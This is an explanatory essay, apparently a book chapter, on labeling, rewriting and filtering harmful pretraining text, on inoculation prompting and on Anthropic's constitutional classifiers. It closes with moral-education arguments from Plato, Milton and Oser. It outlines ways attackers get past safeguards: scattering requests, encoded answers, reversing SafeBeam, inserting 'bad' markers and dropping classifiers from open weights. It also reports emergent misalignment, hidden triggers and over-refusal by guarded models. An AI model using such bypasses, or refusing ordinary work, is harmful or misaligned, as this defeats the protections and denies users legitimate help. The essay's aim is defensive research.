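Besides leaving a harmful page in the training text or deleting it, developers can label it or have another model rewrite it as a warning. For the parcel scam, a model could train on the message with a label that marks it as bad. Or it could train on an explanation that scammers text people about parcels that don't exist and set a midnight deadline to stop them from checking. Either method is meant to teach the model to recognize and explain the scam without giving it the habit of writing like a scammer. This would be especially useful for harms like grooming, where a filter removes knowledge that victims need.

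### Labeling each sentence

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried the labeling approach on models with 124 million weights, which were tiny even then. For one set of models, an automated classifier estimated how likely each sentence in the training text was to be toxic. The researchers then put a "bad" marker before every sentence that scored above a threshold and a "good" marker before every other sentence. With invented scores, a short forum post might look like this:

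| Marker | Sentence | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Good | The match ended two all. | 0.001 |
| Bad | The referee is a brainless clown. | 0.930 |
| Good | The replay is on Tuesday. | 0.001 |

The model treats the markers as if they were words. With *c* for a marker and *x* for a sentence, training maximizes:

log *p*(*c*₁) + log *p*(*x*₁ | *c*₁) + log *p*(*c*₂ | *c*₁, *x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂ | *c*₁, *x*₁, *c*₂) + …

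With this method, called conditional training, the model therefore learns what kind of sentence follows each marker and how to predict which marker comes next. When someone uses the model, software starts the text with the good marker, and the model continues with the kind of sentence that followed that marker in training.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 sentences about referees in the training text are insults. The classifier catches 95 of the insults and wrongly marks 9 harmless sentences as bad. An ordinary model would learn to insult referees about 10 percent of the time. After the good marker, the rate would be 5 in 896, or 0.6 percent. After the bad marker, it would be 95 in 104, or 91 percent. Deleting the 104 sentences marked bad would also lower the rate to 0.6 percent, but the model would learn nothing from them.

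In the actual experiment, the average toxicity score of the model's output was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training. Korbak and colleagues also tested the method on personal information, such as email addresses, and on badly formatted computer code. Filtering, which deleted whole documents with a poor average score, was the best or second-best at preventing unwanted output on all three tasks. But on personal information and code, it reduced the models' general ability more than any other method. Conditional training reduced ability only slightly on ordinary text, although filtering did better on a test of whether the models' code worked.

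The comparison is somewhat unfair to filtering, because the markers applied to single sentences while the filter applied to whole documents. The same classifier labeled the training text and graded the output, so the toxicity scores exclude insults it can't recognize.

Labeling worked better when it began early. The model produced 0.0013 items of personal information per character when the researchers used markers throughout training, 0.0018 when they introduced them halfway through, and 0.0023 when they used them only for roughly the last tenth. None of the methods made the models safe against a determined user. Another language model spent ten rounds searching for prompts that provoked bad output, and its success was still growing at the end.

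### Rewriting the web

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined labels with rewriting in models with 1.7 billion weights.

The first step was to score web pages for harm from 0 to 5. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample, giving a short reason for each score. A smaller language model and a classifier trained on scored examples then rated the pages, and each page received the higher of the two ratings. Using the higher rating catches more harmful pages but also scores some harmless ones too high.

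Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model from Meta, rewrote pages scoring 1 to 3 in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. The researchers instructed it to keep the important facts, explain the risks and make every sentence safe to read on its own. This produced about 100 billion tokens of new text. Pages scoring 4 or 5 became conversations in which someone asks for something harmful, and the other speaker politely declines and explains why. Llama also turned these conversations into articles on the ethics of the subject. The researchers call these articles moral education.

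Rewriting can lose facts. One original page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and noted that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks about an old picture of people hanging from trees, and a parent explains that it is connected to racism. The excerpt printed in the paper gives no place or date, omits the souvenirs, and adds trees that the original didn't mention. Llama also tended to overrate harm. When the researchers tried using it to score harmfulness, it gave a 4 to an article about motorized sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation.

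Finally, the researchers scattered a tag through harmful text, at 5 percent of the positions in each passage. Unlike the good and bad markers in conditional training, this tag appears only in harmful text, so the model learns to predict it there. A search procedure called SafeBeam uses these predictions while the model writes, and the tag does not have to appear in the answer. SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations and checks the probability the model gives to the tag coming next in each. It discards the half with the highest probabilities, then keeps the most fluent of the rest.

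### How much safer the models became

Maini and colleagues report that their method reduced the attack success rate from 38.8 to 8.4 percent. Despite the name, most of the "attacks" were plain harmful requests from public test sets, and the rate is the share that the model complied with. Both figures also come from models that the researchers had fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after safety training. The full results, including those in the preprint's chart, are:

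| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After chat and safety training | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.4% |

After safety training, all three versions refused nearly everything, so a developer who stopped testing there would have seen little reason to change the pretraining text. The versions differed greatly only after the mathematics problems had weakened their refusals, the kind of accidental damage that Jain and colleagues had warned about.

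Nearly half of the improvement from 38.8 to 8.4 percent depends on SafeBeam. Without it, harmless fine-tuning raised the rate from 0.7 to 23 percent. That increase isn't marginal, although Maini and colleagues use the word for their models. The word is generous even for the version with SafeBeam. The new pretraining text reduced the damage from fine-tuning but didn't prevent it. Deliberately harmful fine-tuning is a harder test, and O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model from this project resisted it only slightly better than an ordinary one.

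### What each kind of text added

To find out which changes mattered, Maini and colleagues trained models on different versions of the corpus, adding one kind of text at a time. They measured compliance with harmful requests after the mathematics fine-tuning, without SafeBeam. The last column is the average score on nine tests of general ability:

| Pretraining text | Complied with harmful requests | General ability |
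|---|---|---|
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusal conversations | 25.1% | not reported |
| Plus moral education | 23.0% | 42.9% |

The model trained only on safe pages did 5 percentage points worse than the one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues think it had seen too little unsafe text to learn how to respond to it. The two models' average scores were almost identical, so lower general ability doesn't explain the result. But the 5-point gap is small, and it could be partly chance if each figure comes from a single training run.

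Adding the rewritten pages reduced compliance by 10.2 points, the largest drop from any single step. This result is also the most interesting for the case for exposure, because the pages were supposed to contain no harmful sentences. If the explanation is right, a model can learn what it needs to behave safely from text that discusses harm, without being trained on harmful text.

But Llama 3.1 8B had been trained to be a careful assistant, so 100 billion tokens of its writing might have improved the new model by teaching it to sound careful about everything. Training another model on safe pages that Llama had rewritten in the same formats would have made the comparison more informative. If that model had improved as much, the improvement wouldn't have come from the harmful subject matter.

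The refusal conversations reduced compliance by another 8.5 points, which is less surprising because they are refusal training at a different stage and the test measures refusals. Moral education came last and reduced compliance by 2.1 points according to the chart. The preprint's text gives the final compliance rate as 20.0 percent rather than the chart's 23.0, which would make the drop 5.1 points. Either drop is the smallest of the three, although Maini and colleagues call it the largest gain. They always added the moral education articles last, so the experiment doesn't show what moral education could do without the refusal conversations.

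A developer may not have to remove the original pages, either. *Alignment Pretraining* argues that adding good examples doesn't obviously require filtering. Maini and colleagues built all their additions on top of the safe pages, so they didn't test the same lessons alongside the unchanged web.

They did test whether the harmfulness tag could be introduced as late as fine-tuning. After the mathematics problems, models first given the tag during fine-tuning complied with about 30 percent of harmful requests, compared with about 8 percent for models trained with it throughout pretraining. But the first group had ordinary pretraining, apparently without the rewritten pages or the refusal conversations, and those additions may account for some of the difference.

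### Refusing too much

A model trained on billions of tokens of warnings might start refusing harmless questions. Maini and colleagues tested this with 300 harmless requests that sound controversial, and their model gave helpful answers more often than the ordinary model. In the paper's introduction, however, they mention a modest loss of helpfulness from unnecessary refusals.

Later results from Sam and colleagues may explain the contradiction. With ordinary text generation, their models complied slightly more often with everyday instructions if the safety material was introduced early in pretraining. With SafeBeam, the same models refused slightly more often, but the answers they gave were more often helpful. The unnecessary refusals therefore seem to come mostly from SafeBeam's search procedure rather than the training text.

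### When the lessons should begin

Maini and colleagues compared their approach to how children learn about difficult subjects, first in safety and then with guidance, but they included all the material from the start. Sam and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, tested when to introduce it. They gave one model everything from the start. The others began on safe pages and got the rewritten pages and refusals after 20 percent of pretraining, after 60 percent, or never. They trained versions with and without the harmfulness tag.

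The best time to introduce the harmful material depended on how the models would generate text. With ordinary generation, the models were safest before fine-tuning if the material had arrived after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20 percent worked best. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning of pretraining was generally better, which makes sense because SafeBeam relies on a strong association between harmful text and the tag. A linear probe also separated safe from harmful text most accurately in models that had seen the tag from the beginning.

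The jailbreak results don't follow this pattern. Starting after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining helped models resist GCG, but only when SafeBeam, a special search procedure, was running. With ordinary generation, the timing made no noticeable difference, which weakens the result as evidence for exposure.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model might learn only shallow rules about safety if it is trained on safety material before it has learned much language. They haven't tested this explanation. Starting later also reduced the total amount of safety material, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of timing. But the amount alone can't explain the results, because more material didn't consistently make models safer.

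Waiting also lowered scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. The model that received the material from the start scored 12.7 percent, the one that received it after 60 percent of pretraining scored 5.8 percent, and the one trained only on safe pages scored 6.0 percent. This suggests that the rewritten pages carry many facts. But in the original *Safety Pretraining* experiment, the model trained only on safe pages scored 34.6 percent, and adding rewritten pages lowered its score to 33.0 percent. The two studies' results conflict on whether rewriting preserves knowledge that filtering would lose.

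### Asking for the bad behavior during training

Sometimes a developer wants to fine-tune a model on examples that teach something useful but also something bad. For example, a set of programs might teach a model a new programming language but also the habit of writing insecure code. Two papers from 2025, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*, propose telling the model to behave badly during training, then leaving out that instruction when people use it.

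Wichers and colleagues (2025), in the second *Inoculation Prompting* paper, sketch why this could work. Let *T*\* be how strongly the training examples show the bad trait, and *T*(*M*₀, *C*) how strongly the original model shows it when given instruction *C*. Training then has to make up the difference:

change needed = *T*\* − *T*(*M*₀, *C*)

Suppose 90 percent of the programs are insecure, and the model normally writes insecure code 5 percent of the time. Training has to raise that by 85 points, and the habit will probably persist afterward. If an instruction to write insecure code brings the model to 80 percent, training has to add only 10 points. The instruction mustn't also make the model better at the new programming language, because that would also reduce the pressure to learn the language. Before training, a developer can try many instructions on the original model and choose one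 that strongly brings out the bad trait. Wichers and colleagues found that such instructions reduced bad behavior after training.

The first *Inoculation Prompting* paper (2025) describes an experiment in which models were trained on insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment. During training, the models were given the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Afterward, they showed no broad misalignment when given no special instructions or when told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

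But the models had still learned the misbehavior. Inoculation had made it depend on certain instructions, some of them harmless. Telling the models "You are evil" easily brought it out, "You write insecure code" did so to some degree, and even "You write secure code" had an effect. The last is the most worrying, because a company might well give its programming assistant that instruction.

*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports another difficulty. In experiments on emergent misalignment, the instructions often failed to bring out either the narrow bad behavior, such as giving bad medical advice, or the broader misalignment. The researchers suspect the original models were refusing harmful requests. They tried ten new versions of one instruction and found that asking the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better. If Wichers and colleagues are right, a model that is already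 good at refusing could be harder to inoculate. The paper proposes using adapters instead, which according to its title have "fewer surprising backdoors", meaning fewer unexpected triggers for the bad behavior.

Preventative steering applies the same idea to a model's activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that researchers can use just a description of a personality trait to find a direction in the activations that corresponds to it, called a persona vector. They can subtract the vector from a finished model's activations to suppress the trait. In preventative steering, they instead add it during fine-tuning. The added vector supplies the bad trait needed to match the training examples, so training pushes the weights less in that direction. When researchers stop adding the vector, the model should return to roughly its earlier personality. This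 method avoids having to find the right words, but it still requires a direction that represents the trait accurately. If the direction also represents something useful, the model might fail to learn that as well.

Both methods depend on something the model already has. An instruction to be malicious can't bring out malice in a model that doesn't know what malice is, and a persona vector has to correspond to something in the activations. This gives limited support to the case for exposure, because developers can use a model's having some knowledge of bad behavior to keep it from adopting more of that behavior. It doesn't show that the knowledge has to come from raw abuse rather than novels, news reports or rewritten pages.

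### What an attacker could do with the labels

Labels can help an attacker as well as a developer. In the referee example, the bad marker raised the rate of insults from 10 to 91 percent, so anyone who can insert that marker can make the model more abusive than ordinary training would have. With the harmfulness tag, an attacker might reverse SafeBeam and keep the continuations in which the tag is most likely. Coalson and colleagues' model had a similar weakness. A company that hosts a model can block the markers in users' prompts and keep control of the search, but someone who has the weights can insert the markers and change the search themselves.

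The simplest option is to ignore the safeguards. Maini and colleagues' project page describes the code, data and weights as open. SafeBeam is a procedure for running the model, not part of its weights, so anyone who downloads the model can generate text without it. They may do so only to avoid the slower, more expensive answers that result from keeping and checking several continuations at every step. After mathematics fine-tuning, switching SafeBeam off would raise the compliance rate from 8.4 back to 23 percent.

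The effects of the rewritten pages are harder to discard because they are in the weights, but the refusal behavior may still be easy to find there. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) suggests that training a model only on explicit refusals may concentrate its safety behavior in a few directions, which an attacker can edit. Including explanations and warnings might spread that behavior across more directions.

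For specialist knowledge, the problem is the facts themselves. Maini and colleagues wanted rewriting to preserve information, which is right for the history of lynching and probably for the parcel scam. But a paper on making a virus more transmissible would still be dangerous with a warning in every paragraph. Making each sentence safe on its own wouldn't solve this, because a model can combine facts from many harmless sentences. An attacker who gets past the model's refusals can use any crucial laboratory details the rewriter keeps. Leaving them out removes the same details a filter would, although the model may still learn why the research is dangerous.

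## Can the harmful knowledge be kept outside the main model?

Even if a developer leaves dangerous details out of a model, some people and systems still need them. A safeguard has to recognize requests for them, and a biosafety officer may have to ask about them. The developer could therefore keep the details out of the public model and put them in separate systems. These could include a harm-fluent model, which writes harmful text on request and is used only inside the company, and a safety classifier trained on that text.

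For the parcel scam, a phone company could have a model that knows how to write scams generate thousands of messages, train a filter to tell them from real courier notices, and then restrict access to the model. The filter would need to recognize scam messages but not write them, and the company's customer-service chatbot might not need to do either.

### Earlier uses

Researchers were already using harmful output for protective purposes before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. DExperts, a method from 2021, combines three models: an ordinary one, an "expert" trained on non-toxic text and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic text. For each possible next word, it computes:

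*p*(word) ∝ *p*(ordinary) × (*p*(expert) / *p*(anti-expert))^α

The symbol ∝ means that the results have to be scaled to add up to 1, and α sets the strength of the effect. Suppose the ordinary model gives "clown" and "parent" the same 10 percent chance of following "The referee is a". The expert gives "clown" 2 percent and "parent" 10 percent, while the anti-expert gives "clown" 40 percent and "parent" 5 percent. With α = 1, "clown" gets 0.005 and "parent" gets 0.2, so "parent" becomes 40 times as likely as "clown". The ordinary model's weights don't change. But the anti-expert has to run for every word, and anyone who swaps it with the expert gets a program that makes insults more likely.

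ToxiGen, the 2022 paper that introduced the test set used in the 4chan experiment, used GPT-3 to write the data instead. GPT-3 was given sample sentences about a minority group, either hateful or harmless, and wrote more of the same kind. Most of the hateful sentences contain no slurs, so a list of slurs won't catch them. The harmless ones mention the same groups, so a classifier can't treat the mention of a group as a sign of hatred.

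In the same year, Perez and others had one language model write test questions for another and used a classifier to find the offensive answers. Anthropic later used this kind of automated testing to produce training data for its own classifiers.

### Building a classifier step by step

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built classifiers to keep Claude from helping with chemical weapons. Anthropic started with a written policy, called a constitution, that lists harmful subjects, such as buying or purifying restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as household chemicals and high-school chemistry. The harmless list also includes subjects that share words with the harmful list, such as purifying natural gas and "increasing concentration when working".

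The harmless list also includes phishing, ransomware and counterfeit money. These are harmful, but they aren't chemical weapons, so this classifier is supposed to ignore them. It would let the parcel scam through, and Claude would have to rely on its own training to deal with it.

A "helpful-only" model, trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, then wrote the examples, which were questions covering the categories in the policy, with harmful and harmless answers. An ordinary assistant would probably refuse much of this work. Even the helpful-only model occasionally refused, so the researchers had another model find and remove the refusals.

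Next, the researchers varied the examples so the classifier wouldn't learn just one way of asking. They translated and paraphrased the examples, inserted them into known jailbreaks, and combined these changes. They also described known jailbreaks to the helpful-only model and asked it to invent new ones, including some that span several conversation turns. To reduce false alarms, they added ordinary harmless text from outside contractors.

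The researchers then trained two classifiers, both based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. One reads the user's prompt and the other reads Claude's answer. The second can't wait for the complete answer, because users see the words as Claude produces them. At each token *t*, it therefore estimates the probability *p*ₜ that the whole answer will be harmful. Training minimizes:

*L* = λ*L*(next token) + Σ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ)

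Here *y* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from *y*. The first term preserves the classifier's ability to predict text, and λ sets that term's weight. During training, the researchers gradually replaced *p*ₜ with the highest estimate so far, because in deployment a single high estimate stops the answer permanently.

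Finally, they chose the scores at which the system would block a text, then tested the system on attacks and ordinary traffic. They kept only attacks that worked on a helpful-only model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone blocked 14 percent of the attacks whose disguises were missing from the training data, and with the classifiers it blocked 95 percent.

### What the first version cost

On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude's website, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refused conversations. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers added 23.7 percent to the computation required.

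The classifier sometimes stopped an answer too late. Sharma and colleagues examined 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, cutting off each blocked answer where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, harmful information had already appeared.

They also paid people to attack an earlier prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which is a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. No reported jailbreak got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards gives.

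But that prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, so it would have been useless as a product. The paper tested the practical version only against automated attacks. Anthropic's later summary, *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, reports that a bug-bounty program found one universal jailbreak for the first generation.

Sharma and colleagues also compared the classifiers with trained refusal by trying a sample of the human attackers' prompts on several systems. The prompts succeeded about 16 percent of the time against a helpful-only model and 14 percent against one trained to avoid harm. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2 percent, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5 percent. The low starting rate probably means that many attackers had disguised their questions so heavily that they were no longer requesting anything very harmful. This may also explain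 why training the model to avoid harm made so little difference.

Partial protection could still matter for a long project. In a simplified calculation, Sharma and colleagues assume that a layperson must complete 50 steps and has a 95 percent chance of completing each one with a fully detailed answer. With half the detail, the chance is 50 percent. Based on their most successful attacker, they assume full detail for 60 percent of the steps and half the detail for the rest:

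chance per step = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

An attacker with an unguarded model would complete all 50 steps about 8 percent of the time (0.95⁵⁰). With the classifiers in place, this falls to about 2 in a million (0.77⁵⁰). But the calculation assumes that one failed step ends the attempt. A real attacker could notice the failure and ask again, so the actual reduction would probably be much smaller.

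### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two general ways around the first system. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through harmless-looking text, or have the model answer in a code that made sense only to someone who had seen the question. The second method worked because the classifier checked answers without the questions, so the researchers used one that reads both together.

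Disguises of this kind also make the model less competent. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2 percent normally, but only 32.3 percent with one disguise and 49 percent with another. The gap between the two disguises is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce competence less.

Reading every conversation with a large classifier is expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues added a cheap first check. A linear probe reads the activations of the guarded model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those conversations, the system combines the two scores:

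final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe has to judge each token, although its training labels apply to whole conversations. A harmful conversation may begin with several sentences of harmless chemistry, and ordinary training would penalize the probe for treating them as harmless. The researchers avoided this by weighting each token's penalty:

*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(*z*/τ)

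Here *z*ₜ is the probe's average harmfulness score over the last 16 tokens, and τ controls how strongly high scores dominate. Low scores get very little weight, so the probe incurs almost no penalty for rating a harmless opening as harmless. A confident false alarm is penalized heavily because high scores get a lot of weight.

The researchers compared four designs. They counted an attack as a serious breach if it answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

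| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The paper's claimed 40-fold saving is for the last design compared with the second. Compared with the first, the saving is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1 percent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

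Anthropic also reports an 87 percent drop in wrongful refusals, from the 0.38 percent reported in 2025 to 0.05 percent for the new system. But in the new comparison, the older design's rate was only 0.073 percent, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

The improvement in security is less certain because serious breaches were so rare. Attackers achieved only one serious breach of the final system, in about 198,000 attempts and more than 1,700 hours of work. At the first design's rate, the same number of attempts would produce 3.7 on average. If the attempts were independent, a system no better than the first design would still have a 12 percent chance of at most one breach.

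No one in the paid program found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Outside experts found some for the design with two classifiers, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

### The quality of machine-written examples

Sharma and colleagues warn that a classifier can get worse if its training data includes refusals, off-topic answers, or invented jailbreaks that don't work. They recommend trying each attack on a helpful-only model first. This advice comes from experience, and they did not test all of it in controlled experiments.

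Labeled examples can also be cleaner than real data. Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents for choosing a classifier for their pretraining filter, so they had helpful-only Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer questions about weapons and the ordinary version answer harmless science questions. The best classifier scored 0.96 out of 1 on these documents (by F1, which counts both missed documents and false alarms). Yet adding it to the filter made the filter worse, perhaps because real web pages don't look much like these answers.

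Chen and colleagues also tried to use a harm-fluent model as the detector itself. They trained a "canary model" on harmful documents and compared how well it and the original model predicted each new document:

harm score = loss(original model) − loss(canary model)

A high score means the canary model predicted the document much better than the other model did, presumably because it was trained on similar ones. DExperts also uses the difference between two models, but to steer text rather than label it. On the machine-written documents, the canary approach did worse than two classifiers based on a written policy.

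### What the arrangement proves

Anthropic's classifiers show that a model other than the one answering can catch harmful requests. But the models they guarded had harmful knowledge, since helpful-only versions of Claude answered the target questions in detail, so this work doesn't show that the answering model could do without it. The evidence for that comes from the filtering experiments. It is still an inference from the two sets of results that a classifier could hold the harmful knowledge while the public model lacks it.

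The inference is still reasonable, and it counts against the strongest form of the case for exposure, which holds that every safe model must have learned from harmful text. A weaker form remains plausible, because someone or something has to know enough about the harm to write the policy and the examples.

Pretraining filters also depend on another model's knowledge. Rathi and Radford point out that a developer who wants to filter out a subject needs a model that already represents it well enough to identify the relevant text. Their labels came from models far more capable than the ones they were training. The developer of the world's most capable model would have no stronger model to label the data.

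The classifier may not need much extra specialist text in its pretraining data. Rathi and Radford tried pretraining theirs on a corpus that was half PubMed articles instead of only educational web pages. Its F1 score rose from 0.830 to 0.834 on one set of documents and fell from 0.880 to 0.877 on another. But the web pages already contained a good deal of medicine, so the experiment can't show how well a classifier would perform without any medical text.

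Anthropic's 2026 design also makes it harder to say that the knowledge sits outside the main model. On recorded attacks, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well as the classifier based on Haiku 4.5. Together they did better than either alone, partly because they made different mistakes. The part of the defense that uses the least compute therefore relies on what the main model has learned to represent.

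A model that lacks the harmful knowledge might contain less information for a probe to use, since probes on Rathi and Radford's smallest token-filtered models had trouble distinguishing medical fields. The probe could still be a first check, because it only has to flag suspicious conversations for further checks. It would probably flag a lot of harmless biology too, which would raise the cost of those checks.

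The main model's ignorance of a harmful subject could also help a classifier. Rathi and Radford expect that an advanced model missing a subject would have to work much of it out in its written reasoning. That reasoning would give the classifier more text in which to detect the user's intent.

### Risks and limits

The paid attackers were trying to get Claude to behave like a model without safeguards. A helpful-only model already behaves that way, so anyone who steals one doesn't need a jailbreak. The data the model generates also needs protection because it includes detailed harmful answers and working jailbreaks.

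How much a theft would matter depends on the kind of harmful knowledge in the stolen model. A thief would gain little from a model that only writes scam messages, because a little fine-tuning can remove an open model's refusals to write them. A model with expert knowledge of dangerous viruses would be much more valuable, so its developer would need stricter security.

A classifier also protects only the service that runs it, since anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without the classifier. For open-weight models, this arrangement therefore helps only by keeping the harmful knowledge out of the weights.

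A classifier also can't be relied on outside the subjects in its policy. The 2025 classifiers worked well on disguises that weren't in their training data, but they were trained to ignore phishing. To cover it, a developer would have to change the policy, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. That is much quicker than changing a pretraining filter, which requires training the main model again. Sharma and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage over filtering.

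### Supplying knowledge to trusted users

A classifier can keep dangerous answers from the public, but some specialists need those answers. One option is a database open only to trusted users, as O'Brien and colleagues suggested. If a biosafety officer asked how a certain mutation affects a virus, the system would check the officer's permissions, retrieve the relevant papers, and add them to the model's prompt.

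Attackers can exploit the filtered models' ability to use papers in the prompt, but here it would be an advantage. Circuit breaking would interfere with this, though a provider could probably switch off the circuit-breaking adapters for trusted users if it kept them separate from the main weights.

The other option, Rathi and Radford's idea of teaching the missing subject to a copy of the filtered model, is untested. They based it on their finding that filtering has much less effect if it starts late. But a model whose filter starts late has already read the subject early in training, and one that first reads virology near the end might not learn it as well.

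The fine-tuning attacks offer some support, but the filtered models may have recovered the style of medical articles more than their content. A developer would have to test whether the restored model could advise a specialist.

A database is easier to control than a restored model. The provider can limit access to particular documents, record who reads them and withdraw permission later. If someone stole the model, the database could stay secure. A restored model would hold the knowledge in its weights, so the provider would have another dangerous model to guard. But a restored model might be better at connecting findings from across the field than a model reading about them for the first time.

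With either method, the provider has to decide whom to trust. A virologist at a large university can prove where they work, but an independent researcher may find it harder to prove they are legitimate. A trusted user could also misuse the knowledge or lose control of their account. Trusted access also works poorly for knowledge the public needs to stay safe, such as the warning signs of grooming.

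## What do moral education and the protective professions show?

Both sides of the debate draw on how parents, schools and laboratories have long decided who should know what about harm. Wu compared keeping racist text in the training data to teaching a child about racism, MiguelDev warned against raising a rabbit, and Maini and colleagues called some of their training articles "moral education". People who favor keeping models ignorant can point to high-security laboratories, where few people may handle a dangerous virus. How useful these comparisons are depends partly on whether the human practices work, and researchers have tested several of them.

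### Plato's doctor and judge

In Plato's *The Republic*, Socrates discusses how a city gets good doctors and good judges. He says doctors should see as much disease as possible from an early age, and that it even helps if they have had many illnesses themselves. This is harmless because doctors treat bodies with their minds, and a sick body doesn't ruin the mind. But a judge "governs mind by mind", so someone who grew up among criminals and committed crimes to understand them would damage the mind he later needs for judging. Socrates concludes that a judge should learn about evil late, by watching it in other people for a long time.

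Socrates admits that this leaves good people easy to deceive when they are young, because they have no examples of evil in their own souls to go by. He still prefers them to the experienced wrongdoer, who is clever among his own kind but looks foolish among honest people, because he suspects everyone and can't recognize honesty.

Plato offers no evidence for any of this, but people can evidently learn to recognize wrongdoing without practicing it, since most judges have never committed the crimes they try. Plato's remark about the suspicious wrongdoer also fits the moderation systems that were trained on many hateful uses of slurs and few friendly ones, and flagged both. His advice to learn late is harder to assess. Sam and colleagues' experiments on when to introduce safety material don't settle it, because they changed the amount of material along with the timing.

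A language model is in the judge's position, because it uses the same weights to recognize abuse and to write. Plato would probably also have distrusted the way it learns. In ordinary pretraining, a model reading a groomer's messages is trained to predict the groomer's next word, which is closer to rehearsing the part than to watching someone else play it. Loss masking, in which the model reads certain words without being trained to predict them, is more like observation.

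### Milton's untested virtue

In *Areopagitica* (1644), the English poet John Milton attacked Parliament's June 1643 order to stop the printing of unlicensed books and pamphlets. He argued that virtue consists in choosing well, and that nobody can choose without knowing the alternatives. He refused to praise "a fugitive and cloistered virtue", one that has never been tested against vice. He added that if God had not left Adam free to sin, Adam would have been "a mere artificial Adam", like the Adam of a puppet show.

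Much of the argument from moral education is about merit. A puppet deserves no credit for behaving well, and neither does a person who never had the chance to behave badly. But a scam filter can protect a phone company's customers without deserving credit. Likewise, if a model can't explain how to make a virus more transmissible because it never learned how, its restraint has no moral worth, but the public is just as safe as if the model had known and refused.

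Milton also argued that to prefer the good, a person has to be able to tell it from the bad, including the bad that looks attractive. This point about knowledge carries over better, and it is close to the first premise of the case for exposure. It doesn't settle where the knowledge should come from, although Milton thought reading was a fairly safe way to get it.

He also thought censorship was useless because people bring their impurity into the world with them. A miser who loses his gold is still greedy. That premise doesn't hold for a model before pretraining, because its weights are random numbers and contain neither greed nor knowledge of poisons. It becomes more plausible once the model has been trained on a filtered corpus, since Friedrich and colleagues' image generators produced unsafe pictures after training only on safe ones.

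Even Milton's famous defense of exposure made an exception for material he considered too dangerous to circulate. According to the study guide LitCharts, he excluded Catholicism from toleration because he thought it would destroy other religions and civil authority. Few readers today would make that exception.

### Oser's negative moral knowledge

The Swiss educational researcher Fritz Oser tried to explain in psychological terms how knowing about wrongs might make people behave better. *Undurchsichtigkeit und Kontexte als Herausforderung* (Blanck, Herzig and Loh, 1998) reviews a debate in a German journal between Oser and 22 critics of his theory.

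Oser thought that a moral rule stays abstract until a person connects it with what happens when someone breaks it. For instance, a boy may know that he shouldn't mock people but take the rule seriously only after he has made a classmate cry. Such experiences can come from a person's own wrongdoing, which indignation fixes in memory, or from stories about other people's. The person carries the core of the episode, more than its details, into new situations. Oser called this core negative moral knowledge.

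Many of the critics thought he had found an important subject, but most doubted that bad experiences lead so reliably to good behavior. Klaus Beck objected that an episode protects someone only if they generalize from it correctly, which they may not do. Jürgen Rekus pointed out that people who have been wronged sometimes want revenge. Alfred Treml argued that nobody can remember enough episodes to cover every new situation, so the ability to recognize similar situations must come from something other than the episodes.

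Oser replied that negative knowledge isn't automatic and becomes useful only when a person contrasts it with the positive. He suggested that his next research question should perhaps be why people don't learn from mistakes. He and Maria Spychiger later helped teachers in six Swiss classes treat mistakes as something to learn from. Questionnaires showed little change in the classes as a whole, although some pupils became more open about their errors and the teachers found the effort worthwhile.

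The debate supports teaching by contrast more than it supports exposure alone. If Oser is right, a learner needs to compare the wrong act with the right one, and a story about the wrong act may be enough. A corpus of unexplained abuse provides neither the contrast nor the indignation. Treml's objection also matters for developers, because a model could memorize a thousand scam messages without learning what makes a new one a scam.

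### Teaching children to recognize abuse

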